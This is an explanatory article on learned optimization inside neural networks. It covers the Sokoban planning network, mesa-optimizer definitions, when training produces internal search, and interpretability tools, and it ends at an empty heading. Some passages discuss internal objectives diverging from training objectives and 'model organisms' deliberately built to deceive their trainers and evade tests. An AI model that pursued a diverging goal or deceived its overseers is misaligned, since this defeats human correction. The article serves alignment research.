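# Controlled experiments on learned optimization inside neural networks

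## What does it mean for a trained network to contain an optimizer?

Learned optimization occurs when training, which is itself an optimization process, produces a neural network that runs an optimization process of its own. Researchers study it by training small networks under known conditions and then looking inside them. In one well-studied case, the network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto marked targets. The network learned only from rewards for solving levels, and nobody programmed it to plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found its upcoming moves represented square by square in its internal activity, and they could change its route by editing that activity.

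Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) concluded, with low confidence, in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that their network does not search among alternative plans. An overlapping team, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), presented the same network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* as proof that networks which optimize for a goal exist. New evidence explains part of this reversal, and the rest depends on how one defines an optimizer.

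### Networks and training

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights. The Sokoban network has 1.29 million of them, which is tiny by current standards. An input, such as a picture of a game board, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer combines those numbers using its weights, applies a simple function and passes the result to the next layer. These intermediate results are called activations, and one complete run from input to output, with the weights fixed, is a forward pass. Since only the activations change from one input to the next, anything the network computes about a particular board must be in the activations.

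Training sets the weights. The programmer chooses a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are, and gradient descent reduces it in small steps:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope with respect to each weight, and η for a small step size. Training applies the rule many thousands of times, each time moving the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The rule does not specify what calculation the weights should perform, so researchers have to examine the trained network to find out.

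In reinforcement learning, the network acts in an environment and collects rewards instead of copying correct answers. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The Sokoban network of Taufeeque and colleagues lost 0.1 points for every step, gained 1 for putting a box on a target, lost 1 for taking a box off, and gained 10 for finishing the level. Its training was "model-free", meaning the programmers gave the network no separate model of how the game responds to its moves.

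Two designs come up repeatedly in this field. A recurrent network takes its input one step at a time and carries a hidden state, a fixed-size set of activations, from each step to the next. It applies the same weights at every step, so it has a loop in which a repeated procedure could run. The Sokoban network, for example, runs through its three layers three times before every move. A transformer, the design behind most language models, has no such loop. In a single forward pass it has a fixed number of layers, usually each with its own weights, so it cannot take extra steps on a harder problem unless it writes some text and then takes that text as input. It uses earlier input through attention, which weighs how relevant each earlier token (a word or piece of a word) is to the current one. The computation this needs per token grows with the length of the text, whereas a recurrent network's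 stays constant.

### The 2019 definitions

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of possibilities (outputs, policies, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent is an optimizer by this definition because it searches through settings of the weights for those with low loss. The paper calls gradient descent the base optimizer and its objective, the loss, the base objective.

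Suppose gradient descent, searching for weights that do well on some task, finds a network that also meets the definition of an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call that network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", chosen as the opposite of "meta". The criterion it uses to rank its options is the mesa-objective. Plainer terms for the two are internal optimizer and internal objective. An internal optimizer is the network itself running a particular kind of algorithm, not a separate agent inside it.

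Training, rather than a programmer, selects the internal objective. It does so because that objective produced good results on the training tasks, so the internal objective can differ from the base objective everywhere else. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with evolution, which selects organisms for reproductive fitness. Most organisms, including plants, follow heuristics that evolution has selected. Humans also form goals and search for ways to reach them, but spreading their genes is seldom the goal, and some choose not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an evocative analogy and an existence proof of sorts, and they warn that it will not stand up to close scrutiny.

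A system can also be very good at producing an outcome without optimizing for it. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but runs no search, because its designer did the searching. An image classifier is usually similar, since gradient descent optimized it to make few errors while the network itself only maps pictures to labels. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show whether a system is an optimizer. Any object can be described as maximizing something, even if a bottle cap's objective is only to behave like a bottle cap. Under the 2019 definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure.

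Some programs optimize because their designers built in a search. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, runs Monte Carlo tree search over a learned model of its environment, trying out lines of play and choosing the action with the best predicted long-run result. Hubinger and colleagues describe TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning agent with a tree search built into its architecture, as an optimizer by design. These systems show little about what gradient descent produces when no search is built in, and Hubinger and colleagues are interested in networks that have learned a similar algorithm.

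### Plans, search and heuristics

The 2019 definition is hard to apply to an actual network because "search" could refer to many different things in its activations. Taufeeque and colleagues made the definition more precise in their 2024 paper by distinguishing two ideas that people often confuse.

A plan, in their usage, is just a sequence of future actions. A network *causally represents* a plan when it passes two tests. The first is prediction. Some simple model m, for instance a linear classifier, must be able to read the future actions off the network's present state:

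a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k)

where z_t is the state of the network now, s_k is a later state of the game, and a_k is the action the network will take when it gets there. The other test is causal: editing z_t has to change the plan, so that the network goes on to do what the edited state now predicts. Without this, a classifier might be picking up information that is present in the activations but plays no part in choosing the moves.

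Search requires more than having a plan. It means generating several possible plans, complete or partial, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and selecting the one with the highest value. A heuristic requires less than either, because it is a learned rule of thumb that maps a situation to an action without comparing alternatives. For example, a commuter who turns towards the church spire at every junction is using a heuristic. One who could recite every turn before leaving the house has a plan, but may never have considered another. Only a commuter who compares two routes and picks the quicker one is searching.

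So a network that contains a plan is not necessarily an optimizer in the 2019 sense. Bush and colleagues use an intermediate standard, under which an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. An agent that forms one route, finds that it is blocked, and changes it could meet this standard, even if it never held two alternative routes at once.

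The two conclusions about the Sokoban network differ on this point. In 2024 the team found a causally represented plan but no record of how good each candidate plan was, and so doubted that the network was searching. In 2025 Taufeeque and colleagues proposed that the activations which trace a path also serve as its score, with stronger paths suppressing weaker ones. If they are right, the network does compare options. A strict reader of the 2019 definition could still dispute that the strength of an activation amounts to an explicitly represented objective. That reading would also make it hard to count people as optimizers, since nobody has located a part of the brain that explicitly represents an objective for the rest to maximize.

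### Why the boundary is disputed

*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a 2023 post from a training programme for alignment researchers, argues that today's networks are mostly messy stacks of heuristics with pieces of search mixed in. It therefore advises against looking for a clean search process, since no separate module is the optimizer. The post compares such networks to a chess grandmaster with one second to move. The grandmaster is probably not working through a tree of variations, but relying on heuristics shaped by years of working through such trees with more time on the clock. The chosen move approximates the result of a search that the grandmaster does not carry out.

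Part of the post's argument is that a forward pass has a limited number of computational steps, and that a network without a loop would have to store a separate copy of the same search procedure in layer after layer. A network that used its n layers for n steps of tree search would probably play worse than one that used them for good heuristics. The post also cites AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which still has a rating of 3055 with its tree search switched off, above the best human players. We can't tell from playing strength whether the bare network simulates moves internally or has heuristics good enough to replace search.

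If this is right, networks will gradually do more search-like work, with no single moment at which they start optimizing. The literal definition doesn't help much either. A transformer's attention layer arguably "searches", since it scans many inputs and reweighs them, and the post accepts this but calls it an unhelpful way to think. The post is mainly concerned with whether a network can make long-term plans that would do serious harm. That is a reasonable concern, but it replaces a question about mechanism with one about capability and danger. A network could carry out internal search even if all it can do is push boxes.

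The post acknowledges that its argument about room also depends on the network's design, and that its conclusions would need rethinking for networks with more recurrence. The Sokoban network is recurrent, so it has the loop that a transformer lacks and is more likely to contain a repeated procedure than the networks the post mainly discusses.

One way to handle this blurry boundary is to treat search as a matter of degree. Ivan Vendrov, in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), defines search as evaluating a number of candidates before returning the best, and treats a process as more search-like the more candidates it considers. The scale runs from a thermostat at the low end to gradient descent at the high end. The measure is crude, since an expert who considers two well-chosen moves would score below a novice who considers thirty bad ones, but with it an experimenter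 at least knows to look for candidates.

The thermostat points to a deeper objection, which the researcher Abram Demski raised in *Selection vs Control* (2019) in response to the Hubinger definition. Demski thinks the word "optimizer" covers two different kinds of thing, selection and control. A search algorithm performs selection. It can try any option in the space, get feedback on each, and discard the failures, losing only computing time, because only the final answer counts. Control is different because, for example, a heat-seeking missile has only one flight, and each time it adjusts its fins in response to its sensors, it affects what it can do next. The missile may even carry a simple model of where its target is, yet calculate its course by formula without comparing alternatives.

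The 2019 definition covers selection but not control. It therefore excludes bottle caps, but also plants, which Demski describes as very complex thermostats that achieve complicated goals in complicated surroundings without explicitly representing a target. A trained network might steer reliably towards some outcome in the same way. Demski suspects that such a controller could be badly misaligned, though not through an explicitly reasoned plan to betray its makers, a danger that search makes more likely.

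A controller can also contain a selection process. A chess program is a controller because it plays one real game in which every move counts, but it chooses each move by selecting among thousands of imagined ones. Demski does not claim to have a formal boundary between selection and control. The most promising candidate in the post is that only the end result matters in selection, while every result along the way matters in control. Evolution is a counterexample, since it is clearly selection yet looks more like a process in which each step counts. The distinction is still useful for experiments, because a network that keeps improving at a task after its weights are frozen is adapting somehow, but not necessarily by search. A simple rule such as "repeat whatever worked best recently" would also produce improvement.

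### Building an optimizer on purpose

Biologists study disease in fruit flies and mice bred to have it. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 research proposal by Evan Hubinger and co-authors at Anthropic, gave the corresponding idea in AI safety its name and main statement. It proposed deliberately producing small, contained examples of AI systems that deceive the people training them. At the time there was hardly any evidence on how such systems might arise, and a system that deceived well would evade the tests meant to catch it. Researchers who have built the flaw in know that it is there, so they can check whether a detection method finds it, whether further training removes it, and which changes to the training make it more or less likely.

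The same reasoning applies to internal optimizers. A researcher who finds no search in an unfamiliar network cannot tell whether there is none or the tools missed it. With a network known to search, researchers can check whether the tools detect it. They can also see both the internal objective and the training objective, and find where the two differ. Taufeeque and colleagues use the term "model organism" a little more loosely than the 2023 proposal does. They trained their network to play Sokoban well, as earlier researchers had done, and call it a model organism because it turned out to plan and is small enough to analyze in detail.

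The proposal also lists an objection that applies directly to internal optimizers. The mechanism that produces a property in the laboratory may differ from the one that would produce it in practice, in which case the lessons may not transfer. The proposal suggests producing the same property in many different ways and seeing how much artificial help each one needs. For internal optimizers, the amount of help varies greatly between experiments.

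At one extreme, the researchers write the optimization in by hand. von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, built a language model whose layers contain a solver for a small regression problem. From each token the layer computes a pair of vectors, a key k and a value v. At every position in the text it then finds the matrix Φ that best maps the keys seen so far to their values, by minimizing

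½ Σ ζ‖v − Φk‖² + ½ Tr(ΦΛΦᵀ)

where ζ gives older tokens less weight and the last term keeps Φ from growing too large. The solver can run for more rounds on sequences that need them. von Oswald and colleagues trained models of this design with up to a billion weights, and they predicted text better than earlier recurrent networks did. There is certainly an optimizer in there, and everyone knows its objective, because the designers supplied both. Gradient descent learned only what to feed it. Such a network shows what optimization inside a forward pass can do, and says nothing about whether training would have invented it.

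Other experiments don't build in a solver, but use a task that nearly forces the network to learn one. The usual example is a transformer trained on thousands of small regression problems, each with a different hidden rule. Because the rule changes every time, the network can't predict well by memorizing answers. It has to fit the rule from the examples in its input, with its weights fixed. If researchers then find something like gradient descent in the activations, they have shown that training can produce an optimization procedure that nobody wrote. This is weaker evidence about how often that would happen on other tasks, because fitting a rule was the whole task. Taufeeque and colleagues add that solving regressions in this way is not the behaviour of an agent pursuing a goal.

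The results most relevant to ordinary training are those in which optimization appears without being explicitly trained. Sokoban is the leading candidate, because the network is rewarded for getting boxes onto targets and could in principle earn much of that reward with rules of thumb. But the conditions favoured optimization. Researchers use Sokoban as a benchmark because it punishes a lack of foresight, since one wrong push can make a level unsolvable, and this network had a loop it could use for planning. The 2023 proposal ranks its demonstrations on a scale from behaviour that researchers explicitly train, to behaviour that appears under special circumstances, to behaviour that appears in normal training and even in training designed to prevent it. The Sokoban network falls in the middle of that scale, among behaviours that appear under special circumstances.

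## Why would training produce an internal optimizer, and why might it not?

Gradient descent keeps whatever lowers the loss, so an internal optimizer will appear only if it lowers the loss more than the alternatives that training can reach. Hubinger and colleagues devoted a chapter of their 2019 paper to the conditions that might produce one. They argued from theory because they expected internal optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019 and thought that producing one sooner would require an artificial setup. Researchers can now test several of these conditions on small networks.

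### Varied tasks

Tic-tac-toe needs no optimizer, since a few fixed rules are enough to play it perfectly. Chess and Go have far too many positions for that, and the best programs that Hubinger and colleagues knew of used a hand-coded tree search while playing. Their explanation is that finding a good action takes a certain amount of work, which can be done either during training, by building in heuristics that have to hold in every situation, or by the network while it runs, for only the situation it is in.

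They measure this work in bits. One bit halves the set of possible policies (a policy is a rule for choosing actions), so 10 bits narrow 1,024 candidates to one. Suppose an environment consists of N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Building an optimizer that contributes x bits of its own each time it runs costs f(x) bits. The remainder, P − f(x), goes into tuning, and training has to divide it among the N situations. The model then predicts the x that maximizes

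(P − f(x))/N + x, subject to P − f(x) ≥ 0

Only the first term has N under it, because an optimizer, once built, works at full strength in every situation.

Take P = 100, and suppose that the optimizer returns a quarter of what training spends on it, so that f(x) = 4x. Each situation then receives the following number of bits:

| | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything spent on tuning | 100 | 25 | 2 |
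| Everything spent on the optimizer | 25 | 25 | 25 |

With one situation, tuning does far better. With fifty, tuning can pick only the best policy in four for each situation, while the optimizer picks the best in about 33 million. The tie at N = 4 holds for any P, and with this f a mixture never beats the better of the two pure options. A mixture becomes best if each further bit of optimizer takes more bits from training than the last. Training should then improve the optimizer until the next bit would take N bits, and use the rest for tuning. Internal optimization would therefore increase gradually as the number of situations grows.

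Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The most important is that every situation needs its own policy. Sokoban levels vary widely, but "don't push a box into a corner unless the corner is a target" holds in all of them, and the network has to learn it only once. N should therefore count only the situations that no shared rule covers, and an environment that looks varied may contain few of them. The formula also accounts for the optimization needed to build the optimizer but not the computation needed to run it, although they note in a footnote that limited computing power will cap x.

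To test the argument, an experimenter can train identical networks on few or many tasks and then test them on new ones. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, did this with long sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence came from one of K random processes, called Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. A network can memorize the K chains and identify which one produced the sequence, or it can count how often each symbol has followed the current one so far, which also works on chains that weren't in its training data. Their two-layer transformers memorized when trained on fewer than about 94 chains and learned to count when trained on more. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same kind of shift in three settings, including the regression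 task, in which a network has to fit a hidden rule from examples.

These results support half of the argument. Variety pushed the networks from stored answers to a general procedure, but that procedure was counting, which is not optimization because it compares no candidates. Testing the other half, that training can produce an optimizer, requires a task where the best general procedure is a search and decent heuristics are also available.

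The general procedure did not always last, either. When trained on between 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, the networks of Gibson and colleagues first learned to count, but switched to memorizing with more training, which gave a lower loss on the training chains. The trade-off with f(x) = 4x does not predict this switch, because P does not affect which option wins.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) extends the argument beyond games to any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one that predicts the next word. Hubinger and colleagues also argued that a network trained on text may need machinery for reasoning about optimization, because it has to predict people, who often act as optimizers. The network could then reuse that machinery to optimize.

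### Compression, capacity and memory

A program that can solve any maze is shorter than a list of every turn through one long maze. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it could produce the general program even when the training data contain only one maze. The argument from compression is therefore separate from the argument from variety, though in most experiments both support the same prediction.

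Wurgaft and colleagues give this argument some support. They modelled training as a trade-off between a strategy's loss and its complexity. With three fitted parameters and no access to the weights, the model predicted their transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training. It also explains why task variety matters, since a memorized list grows with every added task while the general method stays the same size. However, the model describes only behaviour, and neither memorization nor the general method has to involve a search.

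The pressure towards short descriptions has several possible sources. Programmers may penalize large weights or make parts of the network share them, and neural networks tend to fit simple functions even without such measures. Evolution was under stronger pressure, because the plan of a brain has to fit in DNA. Gradient descent sets each weight directly, so it has no such constraint. An experimenter could add pressure by forcing layers to share weights while keeping the task and the amount of computation the same. The compression argument would be stronger if this made internal optimizers more common, and weaker if it only made the heuristics cruder.

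Increasing a network's capacity, the range of algorithms it can represent, could make an internal optimizer more or less likely. A table that stores a separate answer for every input can never be an optimizer, and a larger network has more room for one. But a smaller network is under more pressure to compress, which can also favor an optimizer. An experiment that varies only the number of weights could therefore find an effect in either direction, and neither result would be strong evidence.

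Hubinger and colleagues expected recurrent networks to be more likely to become optimizers because these networks can store partial results and continue working on them at the next step. The Sokoban network fits that expectation. The group also expected built-in search to reduce the benefit of learning to search, which researchers could test by training the same network with and without a tree search attached.

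### Whether gradient descent can get there

Training might never produce a search procedure, even one that would be compact, general and accurate. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it can reach such a procedure only if partial versions along the way already improve performance. Hubinger and colleagues call this reachability, and they note that much of an optimizer may have to be in place before it provides any benefit.

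Gibson and colleagues traced one such path in a two-part counting circuit. In the first layer, each position records which symbol came just before it. The second layer then finds the positions whose record matches the current symbol and averages the symbols there. Each part depends on the other, and a rough calculation suggests that early in training, strengthening either one alone doesn't lower the loss. A more careful calculation revealed two small statistical biases that reward the parts separately. One exists because these sequences are slightly more likely than chance to return to the symbol before last. These biases are enough to steer training toward the circuit, and the loss drops sharply after a long plateau.

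The threshold of 94 chains depends on how quickly a network learns to count compared with how quickly it memorizes. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks at that threshold, identical except for their random starting points. Some learned to count early, and the others still had not after 50,000 steps. Slowing learning in the counting circuit roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorization by telling the network which chain it was seeing raised the threshold about tenfold.

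The absence of an internal optimizer after training does not show that one would have performed worse, because training may have been unable to reach it. A researcher could test this by writing a working search into the weights by hand and continuing to train the network. If the loss starts lower than that of ordinary networks and the search survives, then ordinary training had failed to reach a better solution. If training removes the search, heuristics were a better use of the weights.

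### The cost of running a search

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah expects training to disfavor search because search is inefficient. Training selects strongly for efficient use of computation, and a model limited to 10^15 operations cannot consider 10^100 plans. In the units of the 2019 formula, trying n candidates and keeping the best provides log₂ n bits, so x bits require 2^x trials. The 25 bits in the example above would take 33 million trials in every new situation. Even at one operation per trial, 10^15 operations provide only about 50 bits.

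Hubinger and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They expected a penalty on running time to favour heuristics worked out in advance, and tentatively conjectured that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem is never an optimizer.

Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* disputes the compression argument. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's, and the shortest program for a problem is often a search. Gradient descent instead adjusts a computation of fixed size to give the best approximate answer it can. Vendrov's example has 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Any computation used to compare candidates can't be used to run a better policy.

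Many of the comments on the post are about what "simple" means. One commenter argues that simple behaviours occupy more of the space of possible weights, so training from a random start tends to lead to them. Vendrov replies that gradient descent tends to find functions with a small norm, a mathematical measure of size, and that these need not have short descriptions. If Vendrov is right, evidence that networks tend to learn simple solutions does not by itself show that they tend to learn searches.

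Vendrov's post argues about selection and does not rule out control. It also accepts that training may well produce search in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes. Hubinger and colleagues would expect search there too, so finding it in a maze network would not decide between the two views. Chess is a better test, because good heuristics exist and compete with search for the same computation. Showing that a chess network with a fixed computation budget gets much of its strength from comparing lines of play would be strong evidence against Vendrov's view.

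### Guided search and longer thinking

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied to Vendrov that trying candidates one by one is only the crudest form of search. Wentworth uses "search" to mean a process that can take any problem from a broad class and return a plan that solves it. Suppose each square in a 20-by-20 grid takes its own amount of time to cross. There are about 35 billion routes from the top left corner to the bottom right that only go right or down. A program can find the fastest one with 400 small calculations by working out the fastest way to reach each square in turn. Picking that one route out of 35 billion amounts to about 35 bits of selection, and the program does it while examining at most a tiny fraction of the complete routes.

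Heuristics can help a search as well as replace it. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that they turn exhaustive search into best-first search, which expands the most promising branches first, and that Deep Blue's 1997 match against Garry Kasparov marked the success of this approach. Wentworth adds that some heuristics serve many goals. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a useful guide wherever the exit is. A search can also call itself on smaller problems, reusing one compact procedure.

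This weakens the claim that search requires too much computation, but it doesn't show how much comparing plans contributes. Shah finds it plausible that a model would compare ten plans, or even a million, but still expects most of the work to be in proposing good ones. Choosing the best of ten plans supplies about 3.3 bits of information, and choosing the best of a million supplies about 20. Researchers could measure the contribution directly by disabling the comparison and seeing how far performance falls. They would first have to recognize the comparison inside the network, and *Searching for Search* warns that there are many more possible search algorithms than the familiar examples suggest.

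Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, provide another reply. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, DeepSeek's R1-Zero showed in January 2025 that large-scale reinforcement learning alone can produce this behaviour. Such models tend to do better on hard problems when they reason for longer, so training does not always settle on quick heuristics when more computation is available. But Vendrov's argument is about a fixed amount of computation, and writing text adds more. The success of reasoning models is therefore good evidence that extra serial computation helps, but only weak evidence of search within a single forward pass. A long chain of thought may also follow one line of reasoning without comparing it with alternatives.

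### Predictions for training experiments

If the trade-off is right, adding distinct tasks should eventually move a network from stored answers and heuristics to an internal optimizer, and the switch should take more tasks when the optimizer is harder to learn. The number of tasks needed will differ between networks, since Gibson and colleagues changed it greatly by altering only the speed of learning. The kind of variety should matter too. Adding a thousand levels that the same rule of thumb solves should have little effect, while adding a smaller number on which it fails should have more. *Physics of RL*, a toy mathematical model, leads to a similar hypothesis about a different trait, that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely.

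Recurrence and depth should both help a network learn to search. Depth provides more serial steps, within limits that theorists have proved for transformers. Recurrence also provides these steps, and it lets the network store a repeated procedure once instead of in every layer. A fair test would compare a recurrent network that runs for 30 steps with a 30-layer network whose layers each have their own weights. If only the recurrent network learns to search, then storing the procedure compactly or learning it more easily matters. If both do, the obstacle was probably too little computation. Running a searching network for extra steps at test time should help most on problems that need long plans.

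The difference between selection and control implies that irreversible mistakes should favor internal optimization, a condition Hubinger and colleagues do not list. An agent that cannot undo a bad move has more to gain from trying it internally first than one that can explore by acting. Sokoban could test this directly by training one network on the ordinary game and another on a version in which the player can also pull boxes, with levels matched for the length of the shortest solution. The network trained on the ordinary game should form plans earlier and rely on them more. The experimenter would have to exclude levels in which simple rules, such as avoiding corners, prevent most of the pushes that make the level unsolvable.

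## How can internal search be told apart from rules of thumb?

Testing any of these predictions requires recognizing a search inside a trained network, and no single measurement is enough to do that. Behaviour is the easiest evidence to collect but also the weakest. Bush and colleagues require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them and act on them, and each requirement needs a different test. Probes, which read information from a network's activations, mostly test whether the agent forms plans. Interventions, which change the activations to see whether behaviour also changes, test whether it acts on them. It is much harder to test whether the agent evaluates its plans.

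### More time and harder problems

The simplest test is to give the network thinking steps before play begins. The experimenter feeds it the same input several times and ignores the moves it chooses, so that its hidden state can keep changing. A network that searches could use these steps to look further ahead or compare more options. In the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, six thinking steps raised the Sokoban network's success rate by 4.7%.

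But a network can need extra time for reasons other than search. The layers of the Sokoban network mostly pass information between neighbouring squares, so a wall on one side of the board may take several rounds to affect the activations on the other. A rule of thumb will work better once that information has arrived, even without comparing alternatives.

The test is more specific to search if extra time helps more on problems that require more searching. In Sokoban, extra time helped more on levels with longer solutions, but the benefit did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examines on the same level. This counts against search resembling A* but leaves other kinds open. A lack of benefit would be weak evidence against search, since a network that was not given extra time during training may handle it badly. After improving with extra time, the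 Sokoban network did slightly worse beyond 16 steps.

Success on larger or unfamiliar problems is somewhat better evidence, because it rules out memorized answers, but it doesn't rule out heuristics. Someone who keeps one hand on the wall will get out of any maze whose walls are all connected, however large, without comparing routes. Failure is ambiguous too. The final layers of the Sokoban network accept only a 10-by-10 board, so Taufeeque and colleagues had to replace them with probes before the rest of the network could attempt bigger levels. Unfamiliar problems are more useful when the obvious heuristics give the wrong answer, such as a level where the nearest target is the wrong one for the nearest box.

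Even unlimited behavioural testing can fail to show how a network computes its output. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, built two tiny networks that compute the same function, one with a loop and one that passes signals straight through. They respond identically to every input at the moment when the output is due, so input-output trials cannot tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit, however, gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

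### Probes and the logit lens

To look for a plan in Sokoban, Bush and colleagues ran their agent for 3,000 games. They labelled every square with the direction in which the agent next pushed a box off it, or with "never". A linear probe then received the 32 activations at that square and computed a score for each of the five labels:

l_k = w_k · g

where g is the list of activations and w_k is the list of weights that the probe has learned for label k. The highest score is the prediction. Such a probe has only 160 weights, so it can do very little calculation of its own. If it predicts well, something close to the answer must already be in the activations.

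A probe may also succeed because the information it reads was already in the input. To check this, Bush and colleagues trained baseline probes on the board itself, and these did far worse. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) build this comparison into their definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, under which a network has learned a representation only if no equally simple probe can read it from the raw data. They point out that counts of which words occur together contain a rough linear model of geography, so finding geography inside a network that receives such counts would not show that the network had learned it. However, a linear probe on a raw Sokoban board is a weak baseline. Beating it shows that the network has computed something about its future moves, which a good set of heuristics might also do.

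Another worry is that the probe learns the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The tags mean nothing, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

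| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes score equally well on the real task, but the large one can memorize almost anything. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can even reverse a result. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second but lower selectivity.

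*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that these control tasks are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorize each word's tag. A control can instead test for a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a chain of thought will work when researchers copy it into another run. States from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes beat it. A similar control for Sokoban would shuffle the recorded moves among squares with the same immediate surroundings. The accuracy that remained after the shuffle would be the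 part that local patterns explain.

The logit lens can be used on language models without labels. It takes the activations from a middle layer and puts them straight through the network's final output step, which turns them into a probability for every token. The result is roughly what the model would write if the remaining layers did nothing. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens favours some tokens over others until the end of the network, and it works poorly on several models. The tuned lens corrects for this by training a small translation for each layer. Both lenses show candidates for the next token, so they can miss a plan for a word further ahead. If one candidate replaces another between layers, the model may have compared the two or just improved its first guess.

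Probes and lenses don't show that a network uses the information they decode. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict which box the agent would push next, and it scored 74 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure. When they edited the activations to change the probe's answer, the agent's behaviour changed to match in only 5.5% of cases.

### Activation patching and steering

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains patching with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt but overwrites the activations at one layer and position with the saved ones. If the answer moves towards "Paris", those activations carry information about the landmark. Repeating this for every layer and position maps where that information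 travels.

Copying activations from a run that shows some behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the network needs the activations that are overwritten. If a component C responds only when A and B are both active, restoring A alone does nothing, while corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either A or B is enough to activate C, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, and corrupting A alone does nothing.

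A network that searches by weighing two routes may take the second when an experimenter removes the first. A researcher who checks only whether the network still solves the puzzle would see no effect, and might wrongly conclude that the first route played no part. Something similar happens in language models, where backup components take over when a researcher disables the usual ones. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which these backup components made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

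Patching also detects only what differs between the two inputs. A good pair for studying planning is two puzzles that look the same near the start but need different first moves because of something far along the route. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the conclusions can also depend on which measure is used and how the input is corrupted.

Steering edits the activations directly, without a second run. Taufeeque and colleagues used the smallest edit that lifts a probe's score to a chosen level α:

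h' = h + (p/|p|²) · max(0, α − h·p)

Here h is the list of activations, p is the probe's weights for the desired move, and h·p is the probe's current score for that move. Take p = (3, 4), h = (1, 1) and α = 32. The score is 3 + 4 = 7, which is 25 below α. Since |p|² = 9 + 16 = 25, the edit adds one copy of p, giving h' = (4, 5). The new score is 12 + 20 = 32, which equals α. If h were (5, 5), its score would be 35, already above α, so the formula would not change it. Bush and colleagues used a cruder method that adds p whatever the current score. If α is too low, nothing happens, and if it is too high, the agent starts to act at random.

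Any large edit can disturb a network's behaviour, so steering experiments need a baseline. In one set of levels, Bush and colleagues edited the last layer to push their agent onto a longer path, and succeeded 98.8% of the time. Edits of similar size in random directions succeeded 27.8% of the time, so much but not all of the effect depended on the direction chosen.

An edit to a network's internal state can produce the expected behaviour without changing the feature the researcher meant to change. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching part of a state can do this by activating a parallel pathway that is normally dormant.

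Larger effects are not necessarily better evidence either. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied methods that learn which part of a state to copy. In a small language model given film reviews, copying one learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input. The effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so if one part contributes 3 units and the total is 1, the rest must contribute about −2. Training rewarded larger effects, so it selected a direction that the rest of the state counteracts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the method to match the network's own effect, most of the excess disappeared.

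Ordinary probes avoid this bias because they are trained without regard to the edit's effect. Some of the bias can return if researchers try many values of α and report the most effective one, as Taufeeque and colleagues did.

A failed edit may only mean that the probe was poor. In 2024, steering the agent's own movements with a probe worked at best 20.7% of the time. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues reached 53.2% by editing individual channels of the hidden state instead. They concluded that the probes had put weight on channels that merely correlated with the plan.

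### Reading the weights

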